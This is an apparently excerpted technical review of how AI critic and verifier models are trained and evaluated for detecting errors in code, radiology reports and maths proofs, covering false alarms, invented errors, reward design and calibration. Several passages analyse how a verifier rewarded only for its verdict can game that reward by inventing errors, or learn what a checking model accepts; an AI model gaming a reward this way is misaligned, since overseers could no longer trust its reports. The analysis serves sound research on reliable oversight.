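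The natural errors in the evaluation came from answers that a contractor had earlier rated poorly, with a clear explanation of the problem. On these, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, compared with over 80% on planted bugs. Part of the difference may be because a person had already caught every natural bug, which made the human critics' task easier. CriticGPT also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, which is more direct evidence that planting distorted the training.

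The 63% preference doesn't measure detection or false alarms, and both test sets contained only code with known bugs. Even on this code, CriticGPT invented problems and raised nitpicks much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. People who started from CriticGPT's critiques did so more often than people working alone but less often than CriticGPT. McAleese and colleagues call the absolute rate of invented problems and nitpicks "still quite high".

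They could adjust this rate with a search method. The model has to begin by quoting a passage of the code, and it then writes four alternative comments. The reward model picks the best two, and the process repeats until there are 28 candidate critiques. The final choice is the critique with the highest value of

reward score + λ × number of quoted passages.

A larger λ gives longer critiques, which catch more bugs but contain more invented problems. Critiques averaged two to five quoted passages across the four settings tested, with four for the standard CriticGPT. λ therefore works much like a threshold, but no setting lets the model stay silent, because every candidate critique begins by quoting something to criticise. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training other models.

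### Radiology reports

For *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025), Sun, Teichman and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 828 chest X-ray reports and a faulty version of each. They also used it to plant errors in copies of 307 real reports from MIMIC-CXR, a public database, so half of the 2,270 reports were faulty. In *Fine-tuned LLMs Boost Error Detection in Radiology Reports* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Sun explains that synthetic reports cost less to annotate and protect patients' privacy.

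The table shows how fine-tuning changed Llama 3 70B's results on the test reports. "Interval change" covers altered measurements and descriptions.

| Error type | Precision: before → after | Detection rate: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 80% → 87% | 59% → 69% |
| Left/right | 51% → 83% | 89% → 72% |
| Interval change | 50% → 91% | 61% → 64% |
| Transcription | 73% → 91% | 17% → 76% |

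The average F1 score rose from 0.538 to 0.780, compared with 0.683 for GPT-4 without fine-tuning. The study gives no false-alarm rate, but its figures imply that the trained model predicted a wrong error type 29 times across the 454 test reports. Even if all 29 were on different faultless reports, the model would have flagged at most 13% of the 227 faultless reports.

GPT-4 planted the errors in the test reports too, so these scores don't show how well the model finds natural errors. In the MIMIC-CXR part, GPT-4 rewrote every faulty report and none of the faultless ones, so a model could score well there by detecting the rewriting rather than the errors. Some planted errors were also mislabelled. Two reviewers agreed on the intended error type in only 159 of 198 reports, and most of the negation errors that failed this check were omissions from the summary rather than contradictions.

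Sun and colleagues then ran the trained model and GPT-4 on 55,339 real reports. The two models agreed on an error in 606, and two radiologists read 200 of these. Both radiologists confirmed the error in 99 reports, and at least one did in 163. Precision was therefore about 50% if both must confirm an error and 82% if one is enough. It should be lower than on the test set, because errors are rarer in ordinary reports.

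Nobody read the reports that the models didn't flag, so the detection rate is unknown and may be low. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* puts error rates in busy Chinese hospitals as high as 15–20%. If 15% of the 55,339 reports were faulty, 606 flags could cover at most 7% of them, though many of the errors would be of other types or impossible to detect from the text. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic errors may not capture the complexity of real ones, and suggest studying the resulting bias systematically.

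Scores on planted errors also depend heavily on which errors people plant. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, without special training, detected 85% of inappropriate recommendations in X-ray reports but only 34% of physiologically impossible findings in MRI reports. They tested it on the 1,024 faulty versions but not the 256 originals, so the study gives no false-alarm rate.

### Models that plant harder errors

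In *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair*, Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt (2021) trained one model to plant errors for another to find. In their system, PyBugLab, a "selector" makes small changes to Python code, such as swapping two arguments or replacing one operator with another. A detector learns to find and repair these changes, and the selector learns to make the ones that are hardest for the detector. The training data always includes the unmodified code as well, so the detector can also learn to stay silent.

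They tested detectors on 2,374 natural bugs and on the same code after programmers had fixed it. The table shows the detectors' accuracy on the fixed code, converted to false-alarm rates.

| Training | Natural bugs located | False alarms on fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of random bugs | 28.4% | 82.2% |
| New random bugs throughout training | 27.0% | 52.5% |
| Bugs chosen by the selector | 31.3% | 67.1% |
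| Selector's bugs, plus harmless edits | 33.5% | 67.4% |

Training on the selector's harder bugs instead of new random ones helped the detector locate more natural bugs, but also raised its false-alarm rate by 15 percentage points. The area under its precision-recall curve, which combines results at every threshold, rose from 0.108 to 0.160, so the detector had improved overall as well as flagging more readily. Harmless edits, such as renaming variables and deleting comments, made no difference to false alarms with this network. With a second type of network, they lowered the rate from 71.4% to 51.8%, but the detector also located slightly fewer bugs.

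Allamanis and colleagues inspected 1,000 of the best detector's warnings about popular Python packages and found that only 19 pointed to real bugs. One cause of the false alarms was that some planted "bugs" did not change how the program behaved. For example, the selector could replace a test for "equal to −1" with "at most −1" where the value is never below −1. Training then rewarded the detector for flagging correct code. Many other false alarms concerned constants, such as the number of times to retry a connection, where several values are acceptable.

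Newer systems check that a planted error really is one. *SPC (2025)* trains a "sneaky generator" to replace a correct step in a maths solution with a wrong one. A model then completes the solution several times from each version. The pair enters the training data only if the original step leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered step never does. This excludes harmless changes, but also real errors from which the model sometimes recovers. *FormalRx (2026)*, which covers translating mathematics into formal language, uses a second model to check each planted error. This check reduced the number of examples from 56,000 to 52,521.

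McAleese and colleagues suggested that models trained to insert bugs might produce more natural ones than people do. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play (2026)*, a model corrupts its own correct reasoning and learns to recover. In *Hide and Seek with LLMs (2025)*, a similar contest produced a better detector and errors that were harder for other models to correct. But harder errors are not necessarily more natural. Swapped arguments made up 24% of the bugs that PyBugLab's selector planted, but 12% of the natural ones.

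### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Developers often label a solution faultless because its final answer is right. Two 2025 studies examined solutions where this label is wrong. Both call them "false positives", which here means faulty work that an answer check accepts, not false alarms.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, selected 32 questions on which a small model had reached the right answer only by unsound reasoning. When stronger models answered these questions correctly, their reasoning was flawed in 4 of 29 cases for GPT-5, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. These rates of 14% to 48% are not typical, because the questions were chosen to be misleading. The small model's most common flaw, also found in solution B, was performing an operation such as dividing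 by x without checking that it is allowed.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions to three sets of problems. Among solutions with right final answers, the share that were flawed rose with difficulty and was higher for general models than for maths models. On competition problems, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had a higher share than a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters. The share also rose with difficulty in ProcessBench, where it reached 52% on olympiad-level problems. Wang, Yang and colleagues warn that selecting training data by final answer admits these flawed solutions.

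Training on labels based only on the final answer penalises a detector for correct flags. Suppose 40 training solutions divide by x without considering zero. In 30 of them the task is to find the largest solution, so the answer is right anyway. The labels mark those 30 as faultless and the other 10 as faulty. In reinforcement learning, with one point for each verdict that matches the label, a detector that flags all 40 earns 10 points and one that stays silent earns 30. In supervised training, a detector learns to give this division a 25% probability of error, although all 40 solutions are faulty. If it can tell which answers are right, it instead learns to judge the answer and ignore the reasoning.

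In testing, the same labels make correct flags look like false alarms. Let m be the share of "faultless" test work that is really faulty. If the detector catches these errors as often as others, then

measured false-alarm rate = (1 − m)F + mH.

| Detector | True F | H | Measured, m = 1% | Measured, m = 20% | Measured, m = 52% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 80% | 5.8% | 20% | 44% |
| Second | 2% | 95% | 2.9% | 21% | 50% |

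The second detector is better in both respects, but when 20% of the labels are wrong, it appears to raise more false alarms than the first. Even a 1% rate of wrong labels matters when F is very low. At that rate, a detector with a true F of 0.5% and H = 80% would have a measured F of 1.3%.

Human ratings can also be wrong. CriticGPT helped people find serious problems in answers that others had rated "flawless". Checking a random sample of the supposedly faultless work gives an estimate of m. Models can help with this checking, but their accuracy varies. Wang, Yang and colleagues found GPT-4o unsatisfactory at spotting flawed reasoning behind right answers, while Mang and colleagues, using different solutions, measured an F1 score of 0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Pro against human judgements.

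### The most informative faultless examples

A detector learns more about avoiding false alarms from correct work that closely resembles faulty work than from solutions with nothing suspicious in them, which teach it little.

A corrected twin of solution B would note that x = 0 works before dividing by x. Earlier, 40 faulty and 10 faultless solutions contained this division, so a detector that relied only on the division learned an 80% probability of error. If a developer adds a corrected twin for each of the 40 faulty solutions, the probability falls to 40/90, or 44%. The detector then has to check whether the x = 0 case is missing to know when to flag an error.

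Sound functions with faulty twins are also a hard test. PyBugLab's best detector raised false alarms on 67% of functions whose bugs had been fixed, compared with 46% of ordinary sound functions, although some of the fixed functions may have contained other bugs. In training, He and colleagues penalised their detector when its internal representations of a sound function and its faulty twin were too similar. They then trained it further on a few hundred natural bugs and many more functions with no known bug (626 and 118,888 respectively for misused variables). Leaving out either stage or merging the two gave worse results.

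If all the twins come from planting errors, a detector can still use signs of editing as a clue that work is faulty. In twins made by correcting natural errors, the edited version is the faultless one, so training on both kinds would make this clue less useful.

A detector trained only on standard methods can learn to treat anything unfamiliar as an error. Training it on several valid solutions to the same problem, including some that differ from the reference, would discourage this. The unusual ones need careful checking, because reviewers are most likely to overlook a mistake in a method they don't often see.

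The 981 false alarms that Allamanis and colleagues identified by hand would be good training examples, since each shows what misled the detector. Jingxuan He and colleagues gave such cases more weight automatically by multiplying the usual training penalty by (1 − p)², where p is the probability that the detector gave to the correct label. The multiplier for a sound function is 0.81 if the detector rates it 90% likely to be faulty (p = 0.1), but only 0.01 if the detector rates it 10% likely to be faulty (p = 0.9).

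The same multiplier gives the most weight to wrong labels. If the function is labelled faultless but the detector correctly flags it as faulty, the multiplier on the usual penalty is 81 times as large as it would be if the detector had rated the function as probably sound. Someone should therefore check the work behind each apparent false alarm before it goes back into the training set labelled faultless.

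## Invented and trivial errors behind a correct verdict

A flag on faulty work can name a substantial error, a trivial one or an invented one. Here are three possible reports on solution B, which divides both sides of x² = 3x by x:

| Reported error | Kind |
|---|---|
| Step 2 divides by x, which loses the solution x = 0. | Substantial: it is real and invalidates the solution. |
| Step 3 doesn't check that x = 3 satisfies the equation. | Trivial: the check is missing, but its absence does no harm. |
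| Step 1 is wrong because x² is not x · x. | Invented: there is no such error. |

All three reports give the correct verdict, so they count equally towards the detection rate. But a student who believed the third would rewrite step 1 and leave the division in place. CriticGPT's nitpicks were mostly complaints of the second kind.

Precision depends on whether the flags on faulty solutions point to real errors. In the first example, precision was 67% if all 160 of these flags did. If 40 of them pointed only to invented errors, precision would be 50%, but the detection and false-alarm rates would stay the same.

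### How often the reasons are wrong

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors' verdicts and reasons on 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts marked the first "fatal" (substantial) error in each proof and any "recoverable" (trivial) errors before it. A grading model then compared each detector's report with the experts' notes. A correct rejection earned full credit if the report matched the notes, 0.75 if it named the fatal error but missed or added lesser ones, and 0.5 if it missed the fatal error.

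| Model | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Detection score with reasons | Credit per correct rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 21.1% | 73.3% | 55.1 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 70.6% | 55.8 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.1% | 65.0% | 50.8 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 49.0% | 39.1 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 37.9% | 35.0 | 0.92 |

The last column, calculated from the two before it, shows that Claude Opus 4.8 flagged the fewest proofs and gave the best reasons. GPT-5.5's average of 0.75 could mean that nearly every correct rejection named the fatal error, or that half of them matched the notes perfectly and half missed the fatal error.

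Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of GPT-5.5's 95 rejections of valid proofs to excessive strictness about trivial matters such as conventional omissions and harmless notation. The benchmark counts a proof as correct only if the experts recorded no error of either kind, so GPT-5.5 was objecting to points that the experts had not thought worth noting. The older code reviewers tested by Jin and Chen most often invented an error, claiming that a correct program's logic was wrong. Stronger models may invent fewer errors and apply too strict a standard more often, but the two studies used different kinds of work.

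### Why a reward for the verdict permits invention

Suppose a detector suspects that a proof is faulty but can't find the error. Let p be the probability that the proof is faulty, and let v be the reward for a correct flag that names an invented error. Silence earns one point if the proof is sound, or 1 − p on average. Flagging the proof with an invented error earns pv on average. Inventing an error therefore pays when pv > 1 − p, that is, when

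p > 1/(1 + v).

If the reward depends only on the verdict, then v is 1 and inventing an error raises the expected reward whenever the proof is more likely than not to be faulty.

Including sound proofs in the training set helps, because flagging one earns no reward. But even a balanced training set can contain types of problem on which most attempts fail, and a detector can learn to recognise these types and invent errors in the attempts. Lowering v addresses the cause. With v = 0.5, inventing an error raises the expected reward only when p is above 2/3, and with v = 0 it never does.

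### Paying for the reasons in DeepSeekMath-V2

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lowered v by training a second model to check the reasons. The first model, a verifier, reads a proof, describes any errors and gives a score of 1 if the proof is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound overall with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 if it is fatally flawed. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs of contest problems to provide the training labels.

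The first version of the reward was R_format × R_score. R_format is 1 if the output contains an evaluation and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, then

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

Shao and colleagues point out that on a flawed proof this verifier could earn full reward by predicting the right score and describing errors that don't exist. They therefore asked mathematicians to grade the verifier's analyses as well, and used the grades to train a "meta-verifier". This model checks whether the reported errors exist and whether they justify the score. They then continued training the verifier with the reward

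R = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade. It is 0 if every reported error is unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. It is also 0.5 if the errors are real but the score doesn't fit them. The table applies these rules to the x² = 3x solutions, with R_format equal to 1 and a meta-verifier that makes no mistakes.

| Solution and expert's score | Verifier's report | Verifier's score | R_score | R_meta | R |
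|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution B: 0 | The division loses x = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | An invented error in step 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | Both of these errors | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| | No errors | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Factoring left out: 0.5 | The factoring is missing | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Solution A: 1 | No errors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | An invented error in step 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The new factor removes the reward for the invented error in solution B, which would have earned a full point before. It also lowers the reward for treating a trivial omission as fatal. It does not penalise missed errors, because the meta-verifier's instructions count a report of no errors as reasonable even when the proof is obviously wrong, so only R_score penalises them.

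The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The method should have this effect if the verifier had been reaching correct verdicts for bad reasons. But the meta-verifier supplied both these quality grades and the reward, so some of the gain may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts. Shao and colleagues don't report how many invented errors mathematicians found before and after this training.

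The average also includes reports that found no errors, which normally get full marks. If half of the reports were like this, the average quality of the other half would have risen from 0.70 to 0.92. The headline figures may therefore understate both how much the actual objections improved and how many bad ones remain.

In the last two rounds of training, the models also replaced the human labellers. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier judged each reported error several times. A proof received a low score if enough analyses with that score survived this check, and a score of 1 if no analysis found a legitimate error. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with experts' judgements but give no figures. A proof with an error that the verifier always misses could enter the training data labelled as faultless.

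### Training on reasons and corrected proofs

Kong and colleagues trained a verifier in a similar way and measured the effect of each addition. Their grading model had the experts' notes on every training proof, so it only had to compare two descriptions of an error, and it agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time. The reward used the same credits as the benchmark, so a correct rejection for the wrong reason still earned 0.5.

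The table gives results on 94 held-out proofs. The published rates have been converted, and d′ and c are calculated from them. Each row from the fourth onwards adds to the one above it.

| Verifier | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.9% | 51.6% | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 34.5% | 67.3% | 0.85 | −0.02 |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 33.9% | 72.1% | 1.00 | −0.09 |
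| + more annotated proofs, mostly faulty | 43.2% | 79.8% | 1.01 | −0.33 |
| + about 1,200 corrected proofs | 18.6% | 77.0% | 1.63 | 0.08 |
| + eight readings that must all approve | 20.6% | 85.0% | 1.86 | −0.11 |

Rewarding only the verdict mainly made the verifier flag errors more often. Rewarding the reasons as well raised the detection rate by another five points at about the same false-alarm rate, but the test was so small that this difference could be due to chance.

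Adding mostly faulty proofs to the training data moved the threshold but left sensitivity unchanged, as the earlier analysis of the training mix would predict. The largest gain came from adding faultless proofs. To make these, Kong and colleagues had models repair proofs containing natural errors by following the experts' corrections, and kept the repairs that strong models accepted. Adding the repaired proofs cut the false-alarm rate by more than half but lowered the detection rate by less than three points. The detector can't have achieved this by recognising signs of repair, because the test proofs had not been repaired.

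The verifier in this pipeline also receives a reference solution where one exists, so its results may be better than a detector could achieve on an open problem.

### Learning reasons from a reference solution

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) uses the reference solution only in training. Wu and Raghunathan gave a copy of the verifier the reference solution, which makes errors easier to locate. They then trained the ordinary verifier, which receives only the problem and the attempt, to give the same feedback as the copy. The training also rewarded correct verdicts.

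They measured how well the feedback helped a generator correct its work. After 20 rounds of feedback and revision, Qwen3-8B solved 27.4% of a set of hard maths problems with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. They also tried adding a reward from a meta-verifier, as Shao and colleagues had done, and found little effect. However, they had to use GPT-5.2 in place of the original meta-verifier, so the result is weak evidence against the method.

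Wu and Raghunathan also tested the explanations separately from the verdicts, by giving the generator the true verdict each time and varying only the explanation. Explanations written before training raised accuracy by 5.2 points compared with a bare statement that the solution seemed incorrect. Those written after training added another 3.2 points, so training had made the explanations more useful.

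A verifier's explanation can be wrong even when its verdict is right. In one example, a student's solution to a problem about a slow watch uses an elapsed time of 140 hours. The untrained verifier rejects the solution, then argues that "the final answer is actually correct". The trained verifier also rejects it, says that 140 hours is wrong, and then calculates the correct time as 140 hours. The solution is wrong, but the error the trained verifier gives is invented. A copy of the verifier that sees the reference answer can tell that a solution's answer is wrong by comparing the two, without finding the faulty step. Training a verifier to imitate that copy may therefore teach it to give confident reasons for errors it hasn't found.

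### Separating the search from the check in OSVerify

Nie and colleagues use separate components to find errors and to check them. The validator described earlier is one part of the full system, OSVerify, which works as follows:

1. A model splits the solution into two parts and splits each part again, unless a part is too simple to divide. This gives up to seven pieces, counting the whole solution and the two larger parts.
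2. A "proposer" looks for errors in each piece, with the problem and the whole solution in view. It says where each error is, why it is wrong and how it affects the result.
3. The validator reads the problem, the solution and one proposed error, and labels the error "not real", "minor" or "substantial". It does this 16 times for each error.
4. The share of "substantial" labels is the error's score, and the highest score among the proposed errors is the solution's score. The system flags the solution if this reaches a threshold.

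The proposer is told to lean towards reporting an important step that lacks a justification, whereas the validator is told that a wrongful rejection is worse than a missed error. The validator is also given a different standard for each test. For research-level problems, for example, a gap is minor if the solution gives a coherent route to the missing result and nothing shows that the route fails.

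The validator must be very reliable because a single wrongly confirmed error causes a false alarm. In one test, the proposer suggested 3.4 errors per solution on average. To keep the false-alarm rate below 5% when the proposer suggests four errors in a valid solution, the validator can confirm at most 1.3% of such suggestions, assuming its mistakes are independent.

Nie and colleagues labelled every error proposed in a valid solution as negative. The proposer can invent errors in faulty solutions too, so the researchers had an untrained copy of the validator judge each error proposed there five times, using the reference solution. They labelled these errors positive if at least three judgements called them substantial, and discarded the rest. The final training set had 903 negative and 784 positive examples.

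Without this check, training treats every objection to a faulty solution as a good one, which is the weakness of rewarding only the verdict. At a false-alarm limit of 5%, omitting it lowered the detection rate from 89.6% to 84.8% on Putnam problems, from 83.2% to 82.6% on olympiad-level problems and from 62.3% to 60.0% on research-level problems. The validator earns a point for either "not real" or "minor" when the label is negative, so this training doesn't teach it to tell invented errors from trivial ones.

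The main comparison is with voting, in which the same model judges the whole solution 16 times and the share of rejections is the score. Nie and colleagues deliberately used fairly weak models, to imitate work on problems too hard for the checker to solve. These are the detection rates with gpt-oss-120b at a false-alarm limit of 5%:

| Test set | Valid / faulty solutions | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
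|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 50 / 58 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (olympiad level) | 37 / 163 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research level) | 35 / 59 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Splitting the work between a proposer that searches for errors and a validator that checks them helped on all three sets. Training the validator helped a lot on Putnam100, whose problems are new but come from the same competition as much of the training data. It helped much less on FirstProof-Eval, which had no counterpart in training, and not at all on Hard2Verify. According to Nie and colleagues, the proposer had already missed the errors that remained on Hard2Verify, so a better validator could not catch them.

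### What this saves the reviewers

When experts read everything that the detector accepts, the detection rate determines how much of their time goes on faulty work. Let b be the share of candidates that are faulty. Out of N candidates, b(1 − H)N are faulty and slip through, while (1 − b)(1 − F)N are valid and reach the expert. The number of reviews for each valid solution found is therefore

1 + b(1 − H) / [(1 − b)(1 − F)].

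If 5% of candidates are valid and F is 5%, b and 1 − F are both 0.95 and cancel, which leaves 1 + 20(1 − H). On Putnam100, this gives:

- **Voting:** 1 + 20 × 0.616 = 13.3 reviews.
- **OSVerify:** 1 + 20 × 0.296 = 6.9 reviews.
- **OSVerify with the trained validator:** 1 + 20 × 0.104 = 3.1 reviews.

Without a detector, the expert would need 20 reviews. The saving is smaller for research-level problems, where the same formula gives 13.8, 9.4 and 8.5.

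The formula captures little of the harm from false alarms. If F rose from 5% to 20% with H held at 70.4%, the number of reviews would rise only from 6.9 to 8.0, but the experts would never see a fifth of the valid solutions. Nie and colleagues therefore limit the false-alarm rate separately.

### Is a named error easier to check than to find?

OSVerify and DeepSeekMath-V2 both rely on the idea that judging a named error is easier than finding one. Nie and colleagues support this idea with results on FirstProof-Eval, where gpt-oss-120b's area under the ROC curve was 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged proposed errors.

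These two numbers measure different things. The first comes from 94 solutions that people labelled as valid or invalid. The second comes from the errors that the proposer suggested, which a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, labelled. An error that the proposer missed lowers the whole system's detection rate but doesn't affect the 0.90. The comparison therefore shows that gpt-oss-120b judges suggested errors fairly well, but it doesn't show how much of the difficulty lies in finding errors.

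Comparing whole systems is a better test, because it includes the computation needed to find the errors. With about 128,000 tokens (word fragments) per solution, voting caught 41.4% of the faulty Putnam100 solutions at the 5% limit and untrained OSVerify caught 86.2%. Extra computation alone can't explain the gap, because voting did no better with 64 votes than with 16. But OSVerify also reads solutions in pieces, which may account for some of the gain.

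Nie and colleagues separated the two effects better by adding their validator to an existing checker that already divides proofs into blocks. On Hard2Verify, detection rose from 89.6% to 94.4% at the 5% limit on false alarms, and from 0% to 92.6% when they allowed none. Validation seems to help most when the limit on false alarms is strictest.

An invented error can also be much harder to dismiss than a real one is to confirm. Confirming the error in solution B takes one substitution, because x = 0 satisfies the equation and is missing from the answer. But if a detector claims that a lemma in a research proof is false, the validator may have to prove the lemma to rule that out. Avoiding false alarms depends on dismissing invented errors, so the advantage of checking errors over finding them may shrink as the work being checked becomes harder.

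Choosing thresholds on the test set inflates the main results. The 5% limit on false alarms allows two among 50 valid solutions and one among 35, so a single solution can change the result. OSVerify's 70.4% on Putnam100 has a standard deviation of 14 points when the researchers redraw the model's judgements.

Nie and colleagues also chose thresholds for the untrained system on 100 valid Putnam solutions outside the test set, using a method that limits the risk of exceeding a target false-alarm rate. With a target of 5%, OSVerify flagged 2 of the 50 valid test solutions and 45 of the 58 faulty ones (78%), while voting flagged nothing. With a target of 10%, OSVerify caught 81% of the faulty solutions and voting caught 29%. OSVerify's advantage over voting therefore doesn't depend on choosing thresholds on the test set, at least for Putnam problems. They report no such check for the trained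 validator or for research-level work.

People wrote all the valid solutions in Putnam100, which are the official ones, and models wrote all the faulty ones. A detector could therefore score well by recognising polished human writing. The risk is greater for the trained validator, since 774 of its 903 negative examples came from the Putnam collection, probably with the same split in authorship. This could explain why training helped so much on Putnam100 and so little elsewhere. Testing the validator on valid Putnam solutions written by models would show whether it relies on this difference.

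The same model normally acts as both proposer and validator. If it has learned a theorem incorrectly, it may invent an error as proposer and then confirm that error as validator. Running the validator 16 times won't help if it gives the same wrong answer each time. A validator from another model family would be a natural way to test for this, but the main experiments don't include one.

OSVerify's detection results on real research are encouraging. With stronger models, it found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed, and experts confirmed them. The main conclusions survived correction. Nie and colleagues don't say how many other reported errors the experts dismissed, so the precision is unknown.

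### When every reading must approve

A common way to catch more errors is to check the work several times and accept it only if it passes every check. This should also raise the false alarm rate. If each check wrongly fails 5% of valid proofs and the mistakes are independent, 34% of valid proofs will fail at least one of eight checks.

The actual increase in false alarms varies. In the last step of the training by Kong and colleagues, requiring eight approvals raised the false-alarm rate only from 18.6% to 20.6%. Independent mistakes would have raised it to about 81%, so the false alarms must have fallen mostly on the same valid proofs in each reading. Repetition added few false alarms because the mistakes recurred across readings, which is also why it can't remove a blind spot.

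Nie and colleagues found higher false-alarm rates. When one objection in 16 judgements was enough to flag a solution, the rate exceeded 10% on both Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval with either of the two models they tested. With GPT-5 mini on Hard2Verify, however, the same rule raised no false alarms. The opposite rule, which flags a solution only if all 16 judgements reject it, kept gpt-oss-120b's false-alarm rate within the 5% limit on Putnam100 but caught only 19.7% of the faulty solutions. A threshold between these extremes is safer than either.

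### Requiring evidence instead of a second opinion

A language-model validator can be persuaded by a plausible argument. Where a computer can check the disputed point, a developer can require evidence instead. Jin and Chen's filter did this by running the proposed fix. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) went further and withdrew a flag only when they had evidence that the reported error cannot occur.

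The flags came from static analysers, programs that examine code without running it and warn of possible errors. A reviewer can confirm a warning by finding one input that triggers the error, but can rightly dismiss it only if no input does. In one case from Android's audio code, a program rejects any value above 16 before using it to control writes to an array. The value can be a negative 64-bit number, which passes this check but can become 17 when the program stores it in 32 bits. The program then writes past the end of the array. An earlier language-model filter and a manual review had both dismissed this warning.

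In EVIDENT, a system by Li and colleagues, the language model writes a small program that recreates the conditions in which the suspicious code runs, instead of judging the warning. A precise analyser called Frama-C/Eva then works out all the values the variables could take and whether the error can occur. EVIDENT withdraws the warning only if the analyser rules the error out.

The small program is the weak point, because it could leave out the inputs that cause the bug. If the model had limited the value above to the range 0 to 16, the analyser would have found no error. EVIDENT therefore requires the program to allow every possible value of each relevant number. It also checks that the analysis reaches the suspicious operation without skipping steps. If a check fails, the model tries to repair the program, and if that doesn't work, EVIDENT keeps the warning.

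Li and colleagues tested this on 200 real warnings, of which 40 were bugs and 160 were false alarms, so precision before filtering was 20%. They compared it with an earlier filter called BugLens and with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, both of which let the language model decide. All the methods in the table used GPT-5.5. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Method | False alarms removed | Real bugs lost | Precision of remaining warnings |
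|---|---|---|---|
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 41% |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 44% |
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 38% |
| Codex, told to avoid losing bugs | 123 | 11 | 44% |
| EVIDENT, but the model makes the final decision | 98 | 4 | 37% |
| EVIDENT, but the model chooses the inputs and nothing checks them | 116 | 9 | 41% |

BugLens is more accurate than EVIDENT (76.5% against 71.0%) because it removes 25 more false alarms. But it also loses 14 more real bugs, so EVIDENT is the better choice if losing a bug is worse than about 1.8 unnecessary checks, as it surely is for a security flaw in a phone's operating system. Most of the methods leave warnings of similar precision, so they differ mainly in how many real bugs they keep.

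The fifth row is the most relevant to validators. GPT-5.5 could see the analyser's results and still lost four bugs that the analyser would have kept. In three of these cases, it reasoned wrongly about how C handles integers. Giving a model good evidence to judge is therefore less safe than basing the verdict directly on that evidence.

EVIDENT's true loss rate could be as high as about 7%, even though it lost none of the 40 bugs. It also lost none with three other language models, but those tests used the same 40 bugs. The researchers developed their checks on the same 200 warnings, although with a different model, so the result needs repeating on new code.

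The method also needs an analyser that can settle the question. For proofs, the nearest equivalent is a formal proof checker, but translating a research proof into a form it can read still takes a lot of work. An easier option is to require a detector to support each flag with a counterexample where one is possible, such as x = 0 for solution B. OSVerify's validator is instructed to check that any counterexample satisfies all the conditions of the claim it is meant to refute. This can expose many invented errors, but it does not help with complaints that a step lacks justification, which were the usual form of GPT-5.5's false alarms.

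## Whether a detector's stated confidence can be trusted

When no counterexample or outside check can confirm or refute a flag, users have only the detector's confidence to help them decide whether to take it seriously. Confidence is useful here if it is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the solutions given a 70% probability of error are faulty. Calibrated probabilities are also needed to set a threshold that weighs false alarms against missed errors, and to correct for a new base rate.

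### Measuring calibration

Suppose a detector reads ten solutions, five of them faulty, and gives each a probability of error.

| Stated probability of error | Solutions | Faulty | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 1 | 25% | 15 points |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0 points |
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 15 points |

A reliability diagram plots the observed share against the stated probability, so a calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal. This detector is overconfident in both directions, because the observed share is 25% when it states 10% and 75% when it states 90%.

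The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of solutions: 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12. Real detectors give many different probabilities, so researchers first group them into bins. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that the result depends on the choice of bins. Measuring a gap of 15 points reliably also takes far more than four solutions per bin.

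The Brier score is the average of (q − y)², where q is the stated probability of error and y is 1 for faulty work and 0 for faultless work. A lower score is better. Here the score is (0.84 + 0.50 + 0.84)/10 = 0.218, with one term for each row of the table.

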